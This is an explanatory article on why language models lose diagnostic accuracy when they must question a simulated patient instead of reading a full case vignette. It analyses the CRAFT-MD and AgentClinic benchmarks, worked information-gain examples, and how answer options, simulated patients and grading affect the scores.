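# Why language models diagnose less accurately when they must question a patient than when they read the full case

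## What changes when a model must question the patient?

Large language models can often name a patient's disease from a written account of the case. Most tests of this ability use vignettes, which are short written cases that give the history, the findings and often the test results all at once. Fewer tests use a conversation, in which the model sees only an opening complaint and must ask for everything else before it gives a diagnosis. Models usually get fewer cases right in conversation, even when the cases are the same. Researchers have measured this drop repeatedly since CRAFT-MD and AgentClinic, two early conversational tests, but its cause is harder to establish.

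Several things change at once when a vignette becomes a conversation, and only some of them involve asking questions. Poor questioning is the obvious explanation for the lower accuracy and may well be right, but the other changes could also contribute.

### One patient in both formats

Take an invented patient, a 72-year-old woman with a headache. As a vignette, her case might run like this:

> A 72-year-old woman comes to her doctor because of a three-week headache over the right temple. Her jaw aches when she chews and stops when she rests it. Her scalp hurts when she combs her hair. She has had no fever, vomiting or head injury, and light does not bother her. Her neck moves freely. The right temporal artery is thick and tender. Her erythrocyte sedimentation rate is 92 mm/h. What is the most likely diagnosis?

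The diagnosis is giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. Almost every sentence in the case either supports this diagnosis or rules out another. The sedimentation rate, a blood test result that rises with inflammation, is high at 92.

In the conversational format, the model first receives only the information that a 72-year-old woman has had a headache for three weeks. The case file still contains the findings about her jaw, scalp, artery and blood, but the model receives them only if it asks. The patient has little reason to mention her jaw, since she came about her head. The sedimentation rate is even harder to obtain, because a doctor who suspects an ordinary tension headache has no reason to order it. The model therefore needs to consider arteritis before it can obtain the facts that would best support that diagnosis.

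### Who chose the facts in the vignette

Whoever writes a vignette already knows the diagnosis and chooses the facts with it in mind. The American Board of Internal Medicine's *Question-Writing Guidelines* (2025) tell writers to include only the information needed to answer the question, and describe the exam patient as "a convenient fiction". The National Board of Medical Examiners' item-writing guide asks for all relevant facts in a fixed order: age and sex, site of care, symptoms and their duration, history, physical findings, and test results. It adds that patients in vignettes should ideally tell the truth. The guide allows some irrelevant detail, so the reader still has to decide which facts matter, but it warns against following real patients too closely because they are complicated.

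Much of the author's work shows in the pertinent negatives, which are absent findings that bear on the diagnosis. (*Negation detection in Swedish clinical text* uses the term more loosely, for any finding or disease that a record describes as absent.) The guide that UCNS hosts gives the absence of chest pain in a heart-failure vignette as an example. In the headache case, "no fever" and a neck that moves freely count against meningitis. Loyola University Chicago's *Pertinent Positives and Negatives Instructions*, a teaching sheet for medical students, says that such findings show the writer was considering more than one diagnosis. Each "no" in a vignette answers a question that somebody has already thought to ask. In conversation, the model has to come up with that question itself, and the finding is unknown until it asks.

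Many of the vignettes in this research come from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. Jin, Pan and colleagues gathered the questions for *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020) from board exams and mock tests in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions with four answer options each, and is still used, for example in *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks. In one of the paper's sample cases, a 27-year-old man has pain on urination. He and his girlfriend consistently use condoms, which would seem to make a sexually transmitted infection less likely. When asked about recent travel, however, he admits to unprotected sex on a trip to Cancun. The correct answer is chlamydia. A model that reads the vignette is given the man's answer about travel, whereas a model that interviews him might not ask about travel after hearing about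 the condoms.

Medical schools have long tested interviewing separately. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates move through a circuit of timed stations, many of them with actors as patients. Rangiah (2026), in *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training*, traces the format to Harden and colleagues in the 1970s. Older exams often judged a candidate on a single patient, but performance with one patient poorly predicted performance with the next. An OSCE instead assesses candidates at many stations of 5 to 15 minutes each. The actors train to present their case the same way to every candidate, and examiners score each candidate with a checklist or an overall rating. Rangiah also reports the standing objection that a short, artificial encounter may not predict how someone performs at work.

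### The parts of a conversational test

Conversational tests of language models follow the OSCE fairly closely, with software in place of the actors. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one, built from case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The tested model plays the doctor and starts from a one-sentence referral with the patient's age, sex and complaint. The simulated patient is a second language model that answers questions in lay language, using a script of what the patient could plausibly know. A separate source of test results looks up examination findings, blood tests and scans in the original report. The tested model has a turn budget of 50, which is the total number of questions and test requests it may make before it must diagnose. A grader then compares its answer with the reference diagnosis and marks it correct, partial or incorrect.

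Choices in each of these parts can change the score. Ravenda and colleagues deliberately made their patient terse. A talkative patient who recited half the script in reply to "anything else?" would turn the conversation back into a vignette and reward models that ask few questions. But a patient who is too terse can hold back what most real people would mention.

How to handle missing results is another such choice. In *Hx2Dx*, the model learns that a test is unavailable if the treating doctors never ran it. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) instead returns standard laboratory values as normal when the case does not mention them. A normal result is evidence that can rule out a disease, while asking for an unavailable one uses up a turn and adds no evidence.

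### Diagnosis as a sequence of actions

Ravenda and colleagues describe the encounter formally. At each turn the model can ask the patient a question, request a test, or stop and give a diagnosis. It chooses based on the history so far, written $h$, which consists of the opening line plus every earlier action and the reply to it. The encounter ends when the model gives a diagnosis, which it must do when the budget runs out. Chiu and colleagues classify this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a problem in which the true state (here, the disease) stays hidden, each action gives partial information about it, and the decision-maker keeps revising its estimate.

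Medical textbooks describe much the same process without the mathematics. In *Clinical Methods* (edited by Walker, Hall and Hurst, 1990), a clinician forms the first hypotheses from little more than the patient's age, sex and main complaint, then uses them to decide the content and order of the questions, examination and laboratory work. *Using the Chief Complaint Driven Medical History* contrasts this with the traditional teaching method, in which students work through fixed categories (present illness, past illnesses, family history and so on) whatever the complaint.

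Choosing questions to test a hypothesis has a known risk. For a man with worsening breathlessness, *Clinical Methods* compares first asking when and how the breathlessness comes on with asking straight away about his smoking and past heart attacks. The direct questions may solve the case quickly. If they don't, the doctor has learned little and risks premature closure, or settling on a diagnosis too early. A narrow question is therefore not always better, especially near the start.

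In a vignette, somebody else has already done the asking and testing, and the model only has to diagnose. In a conversation, an early mistake can also affect later questions. A model that decides on tension headache at the second turn will choose its third question to fit that diagnosis, and the reply may contain no information about arteritis.

### The conversation gap

The size of the loss is the conversation gap:

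$$\text{conversation gap} = \text{accuracy on complete cases} - \text{accuracy in conversation}$$

The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between a model's accuracy when it reads the full cases and its accuracy when it questions the patient. A model that gets 80 of 100 complete cases right, and 62 of the same 100 in conversation, has a gap of 18 points. Both accuracies must come from the same model on the same cases, because with different cases the gap would also reflect which set was harder. Ravenda and colleagues therefore pair every encounter with a version of the case that the model reads in full.

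The 18-point gap is a net figure. Per 100 cases, the model could have lost 18 correct diagnoses and gained none, or lost 25 and gained 7 in cases it had got wrong from the full text. The gap also isolates the effect of questioning only if the answer format stays the same. A model that knows nothing will still score about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, but close to zero on a free-response test, where it must name the disease itself. Comparing multiple-choice vignettes with free-response conversations therefore mixes the effect of having to question the patient with the effect of losing the options.

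### How much a question is worth

To judge how well a model questions a patient, we need a way to measure how good a question is. In *Hints to Diagnosis*, a lecture given at Charing Cross Hospital and printed in 1856, Salter compared diagnosis to the game of Twenty Questions. He told his students to start with the questions that exclude the most alternatives, and not to ask about points that earlier answers had settled.

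The modern version of this advice is expected information gain, which *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) credits to the statistician Lindley. It is the amount by which a question should reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis, on average, as judged before the answer is known:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(D \mid h) - \mathbb{E}_a\big[H(D \mid h, a)\big]$$

Here $q$ is the question being considered, $D$ is the patient's unknown disease, $h$ is the history so far, and $a$ is the patient's answer to $q$. Entropy, $H$, measures uncertainty in bits. Before the answer, it is $H(D \mid h) = -\sum_d P(d \mid h) \log_2 P(d \mid h)$, where $P(d \mid h)$ is the current probability of disease $d$ and the sum covers all possible diseases. After the answer, it is $H(D \mid h, a)$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_a$ denotes the average over possible answers, weighted by their probabilities.

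*MoBayes* (2026) notes that $K$ equally likely diseases amount to $\log_2 K$ bits of uncertainty, and that a perfect yes-or-no question removes at most one bit. A doctor therefore needs at least four such questions to distinguish between 16 equally likely diseases.

Suppose that only two diseases remain for the woman with the headache, giant cell arteritis and tension headache, and that they are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Suppose also, using figures invented for this example, that 90% of patients with arteritis would say yes to "Does your jaw ache when you chew?" and 10% of those with tension headache would. For "Have you been sleeping badly?" the figures are 60% and 50%. The calculation follows the steps in *MedKGI* (2025) by finding the chance of a yes, updating the probability of each disease for a yes and for a no, and then averaging the remaining uncertainty.

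| | Jaw ache | Poor sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Probability of arteritis after a yes | 0.90 | 0.545 |
| Probability of arteritis after a no | 0.10 | 0.444 |
| Uncertainty left after a yes (bits) | 0.469 | 0.994 |
| Uncertainty left after a no (bits) | 0.469 | 0.991 |
| Expected information gain (bits) | 0.53 | 0.007 |

The jaw question is more than 70 times as valuable as the sleep question. Both are sensible things to ask someone with a headache, and each uses one turn, so counting questions would not show this difference.

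These values assume that the patient answers reliably, and even a well-chosen question can yield little information if she doesn't. If she misunderstood the jaw question one time in five and gave the opposite answer, the yes rates would shift to 74% and 26%, and the gain would fall from 0.53 bits to about 0.17.

*MedClarify* (2026) treats expected information gain as the standard rule for selecting a question, but it is a limited measure of a question's value because it looks only one step ahead. As *ProbMedTOD* (2026) points out, the question that removes the most uncertainty now may not begin the most useful sequence of questions. *Project Hermes* (2026), a system that questions users of wearable health devices, also looks only one step ahead because planning several questions takes too long to compute.

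Reducing uncertainty also doesn't always improve the diagnosis. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026) gives the example of a patient with a cough caused by viral pharyngitis, a throat infection. Asking about pain cut the uncertainty from 0.718 to 0.624, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, but made the wrong disease rank as most likely. Viral pharyngitis ranked first after a question about sweating, even though that question raised the uncertainty slightly, to 0.723. Finally, the formula treats all diseases alike, whereas a doctor may check early for an unlikely disease because missing it could leave the patient blind.

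### What can lower the score

Suppose a model diagnoses the woman correctly from the vignette and wrongly in conversation. Any of the following could explain it, alone or together:

- The model never asked about her jaw or her scalp, or never ordered the blood test. Its evidence coverage, the share of the case's available facts that it obtained, was too low.
- It asked, but the fact did not come back. The script may have left out the jaw pain, the simulated patient may have answered vaguely, or the blood test may have come back as unavailable.
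- It learned about the jaw pain and misused it, for instance by losing track of it ten turns later or by putting it down to a bad tooth.
- It stopped too soon, and named tension headache after three questions with most of the budget left. This is premature commitment: giving a diagnosis before obtaining the facts that would settle it. It overlaps with the failure to ask, since a model that stops at the third question has left most of the others unasked.
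- The answer format or the grading changed. The vignette may have listed giant cell arteritis among four options while the conversation offered none, or the grader may have rejected "temporal arteritis", an older name for the same disease.

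## How much accuracy did models lose in CRAFT-MD?

CRAFT-MD (the Conversational Reasoning Assessment Framework for Testing in Medicine) gives language models each case both as a vignette and as a conversation. *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, January 2025) reported results for four models on 2,000 cases. When choosing among four listed diagnoses, GPT-4, the best of the models, got 82.0% of the cases right from the vignettes and 62.7% in conversation, a conversation gap of 19.3 points. When it had to name the disease itself, its accuracy fell from 48.6% to 26.4%, a gap of 22.2 points.

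Johri and colleagues tested the November 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, along with two small open-weight models, Mistral-v2-7b from Mistral AI and LLaMA-2-7b from Meta. All four are now outdated, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The design of the test is still useful because it compares several possible causes of the accuracy loss on the same cases.

### Four ways to present a case

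The 2,000 case vignettes cover 12 medical specialties. Johri and colleagues took 1,800 of them from the American part of MedQA, keeping only questions that ask for a diagnosis. Another 100 are skin cases from a public question bank. Three dermatologists wrote the last 100, also on skin disease, because models might have memorized the public cases in training.

Each model diagnosed every case in four formats:

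- It read the full vignette.
- It questioned a simulated patient and then gave a diagnosis.
- It saw only the patient's opening complaint and could ask nothing.
- It read a summary of the conversation, which GPT-3.5 had written as a single paragraph from the patient's replies.

In the conversations, the model asked one short question at a time. Johri and colleagues set no turn budget and told the model to continue until it was "100% confident". The conversation ended when the model gave a final diagnosis or sent a message without a question mark. The simulated patient answered in one sentence, revealing only what the model had asked about. The researchers ran each case five times, for a total of 10,000 conversations per model.

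Johri and colleagues then deleted the diagnosis that had ended the conversation. They either showed the model four options or asked it to name the disease without any. Any options appeared only after the model had finished asking questions, so they could not have helped it decide what to ask.

GPT-4 graded the free-response answers. It accepted synonyms, as well as "lymphoma" when the reference diagnosis was Hodgkin's lymphoma. It rejected "Hodgkin's lymphoma" when the reference diagnosis was lymphoma, because the vignette might not support the more specific answer.

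The table gives accuracy in percent, with the conversation gap in percentage points.

| Model | Answer format | Vignette | Conversation | Complaint only | Summary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Four options | 82.0 | 62.7 | 52.0 | 66.9 | 19.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Four options | 65.7 | 46.7 | 43.5 | 50.7 | 19.0 |
| Mistral-v2-7b | Four options | 63.7 | 42.6 | 44.8 | 51.3 | 21.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7b | Four options | 39.5 | 31.9 | 30.4 | 33.5 | 7.6 |
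| GPT-4 | Free response | 48.6 | 26.4 | 13.3 | 27.2 | 22.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Free response | 37.5 | 16.9 | 12.3 | 17.4 | 20.6 |
| Mistral-v2-7b | Free response | 22.2 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 15.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7b | Free response | 16.9 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 8.1 | 10.3 |

All eight gaps are statistically significant. LLaMA-2-7b has the smallest gap when given answer options, but only because its accuracy was already low with the whole vignette (39.5%, not far above guessing).

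### How much asking recovered

With four answer options, GPT-4 scored 52.0% from the opening complaint alone and 82.0% from the full vignette, a difference of 30.0 points. GPT-4 gained 10.7 of those points (36%) by asking questions. In free response, the difference was 35.3 points, and GPT-4 gained 13.1 of them (37%) by asking questions.

The other models gained much less. GPT-3.5 recovered 3.2 of 22.2 points with answer options, and LLaMA-2-7b recovered 1.5 of 9.1. Mistral-v2-7b scored slightly lower after a whole conversation than from the complaint alone, but it scored 6.5 points higher from GPT-3.5's summary of the conversation than from the complaint. The conversation therefore contained helpful facts, but the model could use them only in summary form.

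### What the summaries show

Johri and colleagues introduced the summaries to test whether models have trouble combining facts spread over many turns. A summary contains only what the patient revealed, so it can't make up for a question the model never asked. If models lost accuracy mostly because the facts were scattered, putting those facts in one paragraph should restore most of it.

When GPT-4 had answer options, the summaries recovered 4.2 of the 19.3 points it lost in conversation. In free response, they recovered 0.8 of 22.2 points, which was not a significant difference. GPT-3.5 followed the same pattern, gaining 4.0 points with options and 0.5 without, and the 0.5-point gain was not significant.

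If GPT-4 had lost accuracy only because it read conversations poorly, the summaries should have helped in both answer formats. Their small effect suggests that most of the loss came from facts missing from the conversation. With four options, a partial history may be enough to choose between the listed diseases, so a clearer presentation can change the answer. Naming the disease without options may require the missing facts, which a summary can't add.

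The scoring may explain some of the 4.2 points. After some conversations, the model refused to choose an option because it had too little information, and Johri and colleagues counted each refusal as wrong. A guess would have been right about a quarter of the time. If the model refused less often after reading a summary, its score would have risen even without a better understanding of the case.

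The summaries could also have hidden a benefit, because GPT-3.5 wrote them from the patient's replies without the questions. In a sample conversation, the model asks a man with a sudden rash whether he has been in contact with any new substances or environments. He replies, "No, I've just been in the hospital." Without the question, nobody can tell what he was denying, so a pertinent negative is lost. A cleaner test would give the model every fact, but in pieces.

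An earlier version of the study found the opposite pattern, which is a further reason for caution. *Guidelines For Rigorous Evaluation of Clinical LLMs For Conversational Reasoning* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2023) tested a March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 140 skin cases. With answer options, accuracy was about the same in conversation (85.4%) as from the summary (85.6%). In free response, on cases with a single possible answer, summaries raised accuracy from 43.1% to 60.7%.

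The instructions probably explain much of that rise. In the conversations, the researchers asked GPT-4 for a differential diagnosis, which normally means a list of candidate diseases, but the grader gave no credit for an answer that named more than one. With the summaries, they asked for the name of the correct diagnosis. They also asked for a single name after the opening complaint, and GPT-4 scored 58.1%, well above its score after a full conversation. Questioning the patient is unlikely to have made GPT-4 so much worse at diagnosis. In the 2025 study, the researchers told the model to give only one diagnosis and asked for it again after the conversation, and the large free-response gain from summaries did not reappear.

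Some later models also gained little from summaries. Rajpurkar Lab, the Harvard group that maintains CRAFT-MD, has published scores for several models from 2024. With answer options, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 74.5% in conversation and 76.8% from summaries. Without options, it scored 36.5% in conversation and only 32.1% from summaries.

### The cost of removing the options

Removing the four answer options lowered GPT-4's accuracy more than making it question the patient did. When GPT-4 read the full vignettes, removing the options lowered its accuracy by 33.4 points, from 82.0% to 48.6%. When it kept the options but had to question the patient, its accuracy fell by 19.3 points. Both changes together lowered it by 55.6 points, to 26.4%.

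Some of the 33.4 points reflect a problem with the cases. An exam question works if one of its four options fits better than the others. Without the options, other diseases may fit the same facts equally well, and a model can give a reasonable answer that the grader marks wrong. A dermatologist who reviewed the public skin cases found that some had several possible diagnoses.

The 100 new skin cases avoid this problem, because the dermatologists wrote each one to have a single most likely diagnosis. GPT-4's results on them look quite different:

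| GPT-4 on the new skin cases | Vignette | Conversation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 85.2 | 79.6 | 5.6 |
| Free response | 81.8 | 57.2 | 24.6 |

Removing the answer options lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points on the vignettes, but by 22.4 points in conversation. The options help a model much more when the history is incomplete, because they rule out every disease that isn't listed. Multiple-choice scores can therefore hide most of the accuracy lost to an incomplete interview. These results come from 100 cases in one specialty, so the exact sizes may not hold elsewhere.

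The new cases also make it unlikely that ambiguous or memorized questions alone explain the conversation gap. On new cases with one best answer, GPT-4's free-response accuracy was 24.6 points lower in conversation than from vignettes. The gap was similar on the MedQA skin cases that the dermatologist judged to have a single most likely diagnosis, where accuracy was 65.0% from vignettes and 41.2% in conversation.

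Answer options help a model mostly because the list is short. In the earlier version of the study, the researchers also gave the models a list of 381 diseases to choose from, which covered every condition in their data. GPT-4's accuracy in conversation was 85.4% with four options, 57.2% with 381 and 39.9% with none. GPT-3.5 did worse with the long list (20.1%) than with no list (44.4%).

### Missing examination findings

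Unlike the models in *Hx2Dx*, the model in the 2025 study could not examine the patient or order a test. The simulated patient had the whole vignette and might have passed on a result if the model asked about it. But the researchers told the model to ask about symptoms, past illnesses, medications and family history, and did not mention examinations or tests.

The earlier study gives an idea of how much this matters. There, the researchers gave the model the examination findings after its interview, and then repeated the test without them. These are the results with four options:

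| Information given to the model | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full vignette | 91.9 | 83.3 |
| Interview and examination findings | 85.4 | 72.4 |
| Interview only | 77.4 | 64.2 |
| Examination findings, age and sex only | 74.7 | 69.8 |

GPT-4 scored 14.5 points lower with the interview alone than with the vignette. Adding the examination findings recovered 8.0 of those points with no extra questions. GPT-3.5 did better with the findings alone than with the interview alone. Skin disease is an extreme case, because the appearance of a rash can nearly settle the diagnosis and exam writers tend to describe it in textbook terms.

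The results by specialty in the 2025 study fit the same explanation. GPT-4's accuracy loss when given answer options ranged from 10.9 points in dermatology to 27.1 in endocrinology. Patients can describe a rash, but doctors in endocrinology rely heavily on blood tests for hormone levels, which patients can't feel. This evidence is only suggestive, because the specialties also differ in other ways and some contain few cases.

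Johri and colleagues also supplied visible findings directly, by giving GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, 74 cases that depended heavily on a photograph. In conversation, with four options to choose from, it got 49.2% right with the photograph and 46.8% without it, which was not a significant difference. The photograph made no significant difference to its vignette scores either, so GPT-4V was probably too poor at reading medical images for this experiment to show how much seeing a finding helps.

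### What dermatologists found in the dialogues

Dermatologists read 180 of the conversations, 45 from each model, because accuracy alone can't show whether a model asked good questions. All 180 were about skin cases with a single most likely diagnosis. The dermatologists judged whether the model had obtained the relevant history, leaving aside examination and laboratory findings, and whether one diagnosis was clearly the most likely by the time the model stopped asking.

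| Model | Complete history | One diagnosis most likely at the end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 32 of 45 (71%) | 24 of 45 (53%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 14 of 45 (31%) | 14 of 45 (31%) |
| Mistral-v2-7b | 4 of 45 (9%) | 5 of 45 (11%) |
| LLaMA-2-7b | 23 of 45 (51%) | 16 of 45 (36%) |

GPT-4 missed part of the history in 13 of its 45 conversations, which is the study's most direct evidence that it failed to ask for facts it could have obtained. It also ended 21 conversations before any one diagnosis stood out, which looks like premature commitment.

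However, GPT-4 obtained a complete history in 32 conversations, but one diagnosis stood out in only 24. So in at least eight of those 21 conversations, it had the complete history and still no single diagnosis stood out. More questions about the history would not have settled these cases, though an examination might have.

Obtaining a history and diagnosing from it are also separate skills. LLaMA-2-7b obtained a complete history more often than GPT-3.5 in this sample, although the difference was not statistically significant. Yet across all the skin cases, when the models conversed with the patient and were given answer options, LLaMA-2-7b diagnosed 34.6% correctly, compared with 54.9% for GPT-3.5.

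When Harvard Medical School announced the study, senior author Pranav Rajpurkar said the models struggled to ask the right questions at the right time, piece together scattered information and reason through symptoms. The results support the first point, at least for 2023 models. The evidence for the second is weaker, because the summaries helped GPT-4 so little.

### How reliable were the simulated patient and the grader?

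The dermatologists checked the simulated patient in the same 180 dialogues. When the vignette contained the answer to a question, the patient answered accurately 99.995% of the time. That figure is too precise for so few dialogues, but errors were evidently very rare. The answers were relevant and complete 94.25% of the time, and most of the incomplete answers occurred when the model had asked several things at once. The patient used medical terms in 7.22% of the conversations, whereas every vignette contained them. The models may therefore have lost some accuracy in conversation because they had to recognize a disease from a patient's own words.

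The patient was less reliable when the vignette did not contain the answer. Sometimes it replied that the information was unavailable, and sometimes it denied the symptom. For example, if a vignette about giant cell arteritis doesn't mention the jaw, a model might ask whether the patient's jaw aches when she chews. That is a good question, but the patient may say no, which counts as evidence against the correct diagnosis. Johri and colleagues acknowledge that such answers may have made the models look less accurate than they were.

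The grader agreed with a dermatologist on 93.35% of the answers that both marked. Those answers came from free-response vignettes on skin disease, so the figure doesn't measure how well the grader marked answers given after a conversation.

Johri and colleagues also tested two dermatologists on the skin vignettes. One chose from four options and got 86% right, and the other answered without options and got 87% right. Removing the options seems to have made little difference, although this compares two different people. Neither dermatologist questioned the simulated patient, so CRAFT-MD has no human score to compare with GPT-4's 62.7%. It also doesn't measure how much accuracy a doctor would lose if the patient gave one-sentence answers and couldn't be examined.

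## What does the larger drop in AgentClinic measure?

AgentClinic is a simulated clinic in which a language model works as the doctor. In its best-known result, models' accuracy on MedQA problems can fall to below a tenth of its multiple-choice level when they have to question a patient and order tests. This drop is much larger than any in CRAFT-MD, but it doesn't measure the effect of questioning alone, because the interview also removes the answer options. The figure probably describes a single weak model from 2023.

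### Four agents and one case file

*AgentClinic* (2024) divides the encounter among four agents, each a language model with its own instructions. The doctor agent is the model under test, and the patient agent simulates the patient. A measurement agent reports examination findings and test results. A moderator agent grades the doctor's diagnosis by checking whether it names the same disease as the reference diagnosis.

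The researchers turned each MedQA question into a script by having GPT-4 sort its contents into a structured file, which they then checked by hand. Each agent receives only its own part of the file. If the case were the 72-year-old woman with the headache, the doctor's part would be a short task, such as finding the cause of an older woman's headache. The patient's part would list her aching jaw, sore scalp and absence of fever. The measurement agent's part would list the tender artery and the sedimentation rate, and only the moderator's part would include the diagnosis, giant cell arteritis.

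One further set of cases draws on MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records. Another uses case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), in which the doctor must also interpret medical images such as scans or photographs of skin.

The doctor is limited to 20 interactions, counting both questions and test requests. Its instructions include this limit but no answer options, so it must name the disease itself.

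The doctor can therefore examine the patient, which the models in CRAFT-MD could not do. But the measurement agent reports a normal result for any test that the case file doesn't mention. If the doctor suspects arteritis and orders a temporal artery biopsy, the usual way to confirm it, the result comes back normal. Like the wrongly denied symptoms in CRAFT-MD, this result is false evidence against the correct diagnosis.

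### Finding the score behind "below a tenth"

In the 2024 results on the MedQA cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, diagnosing 62.1% correctly. GPT-4 scored 51.6%, and GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, scored 34.2%. Meta's Llama 2 70B-chat came last with 4.5%. All four models are now outdated.

A model's accuracy can fall below a tenth of its MedQA score only if it scores under 10% in AgentClinic, since no MedQA score exceeds 100%. Llama 2 70B-chat, which scored 4.5% in AgentClinic, is the obvious candidate, but its accuracy fell that far only if it scored more than 45% on MedQA.

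The 2024 paper plots the models' MedQA scores beside their AgentClinic scores, but its text doesn't state the values. Several of the same researchers had published MedQA scores a few months earlier. Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models*, tested six models on 1,273 MedQA questions with the answer options shown. Two of those models also appear among the AgentClinic scores above:

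| Model | MedQA with options (%) | AgentClinic-MedQA (%) | Share of MedQA accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.7 | 51.6 | 71% |
| Llama 2 70B-chat | 35.7 | 4.5 | 13% |

On these figures, Llama 2 kept about an eighth of its accuracy, a large loss but not a fall to below a tenth. The plotted score may come from a different run. Schmidgall and colleagues told the models to reply with only a single letter, and a prompt that let them reason first might have produced a higher score.

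Guessing also inflates the starting score. If a model could answer 20% of the questions without guessing and picked at random among five options on the rest, it would get 36% right, which is almost exactly Llama 2's score. Llama 2's 4.5% in AgentClinic is a little under a quarter of that 20%. For GPT-4, the same calculation gives about 66% answered without guessing, and its 51.6% in AgentClinic is nearly four-fifths of that.

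This correction is crude, because models can often rule out some options without knowing the answer. But it shows that the ratio depends strongly on the starting format. Most of the weakest model's exam score may have come from guessing, and in AgentClinic it had no list of options to guess from.

### Did the models face the same cases?

The two columns in the table don't come from the same set of questions. Many MedQA questions don't ask for a diagnosis. One example in *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* asks whether a surgical resident should disclose that he accidentally cut a patient's tendon, which couldn't be made into a diagnostic interview. Another asks what to do next for a woman who has regular mammograms.

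Some of the exam questions can't be answered. Schmidgall and colleagues estimate that about 5.3% refer to a photograph that the dataset doesn't include. A physician who reviewed sample questions for *Medmarks* found the same problem. One question asked how to treat a man with chest pain, but the electrocardiogram needed to decide was missing. Questions like these lower a model's exam score for reasons unrelated to its ability to diagnose.

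Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2026), on the project page for *AgentClinic*, which accompanies the version in *npj Digital Medicine*, repeat the "below a tenth" figure and describe the comparison as one between the same MedQA problems in two formats. If both scores do come from the same cases, differences in difficulty can't explain the drop. The text of the 2024 paper doesn't settle whether they do. Even with identical cases, though, the comparison would change much more than who has to gather the facts:

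| | MedQA exam question | AgentClinic-MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Case facts | All in the text | Divided between the patient and measurement agents |
| Tests the case doesn't mention | No result given | Reported as normal |
| Answer | One of the listed options | A disease named without options |
| Grading | Match with the correct option | Judgment by the moderator agent |
| Limit | None | 20 interactions, including test requests |

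In CRAFT-MD, removing the answer options from full vignettes lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 33.4 points on the main set of cases but by only 3.4 on the new skin cases. GPT-4's drop in AgentClinic is 21 points, so the missing options could explain all of it or very little. We therefore can't tell from the scores how much accuracy GPT-4 lost by having to ask questions.

GPT-4 did better in AgentClinic than in the most similar part of CRAFT-MD, correctly naming the disease in 51.6% of AgentClinic's MedQA cases and 26.4% of CRAFT-MD's free-response conversations. Access to examination findings and test results may have helped, but the cases, graders and instructions also differed. AgentClinic's drop looks larger mainly because its headline result is for the worst model and is compared with a multiple-choice score.

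The researchers would also need free-response diagnoses from the complete case files, graded by the same moderator, to measure a conversation gap. That gap would still include the effects of false normal results and the turn limit.

### Fewer and more interactions

The researchers also varied the turn budget for GPT-4. These tests hold the answer format constant, so they say more about the interview itself:

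| Interactions allowed | GPT-4 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25 |
| 15 | 38 |
| 20 | 52 |
| 25 | 48 |
| 30 | 43 |

Cutting the budget from 20 interactions to 10 reduced GPT-4's accuracy by 27 points, which was more than half. This was probably partly because GPT-4 had obtained too few facts. But in some of the 10-interaction cases it never gave a diagnosis, and the test counts a missing diagnosis as wrong, so some of the loss reflects a failure to finish on time. The researchers could have separated these two effects by stopping the interview after ten interactions and then asking for a diagnosis, as Johri and colleagues did at the end of each CRAFT-MD conversation.

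The drop in accuracy beyond 20 interactions is harder to interpret. A higher limit lets the model collect more evidence, and it can still stop early, so a perfect diagnostician would never do worse with 30 interactions than with 20. GPT-4 may have had trouble with the longer transcript, or collected misleading normal results. It may also have asked different questions from the start, because its instructions told it how many it could ask.

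Chance could also explain the smaller differences. Even with 200 cases, a difference of 4 points would be well within sampling error, and one of 9 points would be borderline. The drop at 10 interactions is much too large to attribute to chance. So the results support the claim that allowing few interactions lowers accuracy, but they are only weak evidence that allowing many does.

### Who plays the patient

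GPT-4 played both the doctor and the patient in the main comparison. When GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI, played the patient instead, GPT-4's accuracy as the doctor fell. The doctor model and the cases were unchanged, so the drop came from the change in patient model. The AgentClinic project page also reports that the choice of patient model substantially affects performance.

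Two explanations are plausible. GPT-4 may be a better patient for any doctor model, for instance because it volunteers a useful symptom where a weaker model only answers "no". Or a model may communicate more easily with a copy of itself, which would give GPT-4 an advantage over every other model in the main comparison. Testing every doctor model with every patient model would help to distinguish these explanations.

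GPT-4o scored 17 points below GPT-4, which is odd. With 200 cases, chance would rarely produce such a large gap between equally good models. A same-model advantage could explain part of the gap, since GPT-4 also played the patient. The patient's general helpfulness could not explain it, because both models questioned the same patient.

The two models scored closer together in some of the paper's other experiments, so the 17-point gap may not reflect a stable difference in diagnostic ability. GPT-4o may also have stopped earlier or ordered fewer useful tests. Checking this would require more than accuracy figures; we would need to know how much of the relevant evidence each model gathered and when it committed to a diagnosis.

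### Why exam scores predicted so little

AgentClinic found that a model's accuracy on MedQA only weakly predicted its accuracy with the benchmark's simulated patients. Interviewing may be a separate skill from medical knowledge, but the correlation would also be weak if some models were bad at following the rules of the simulation.

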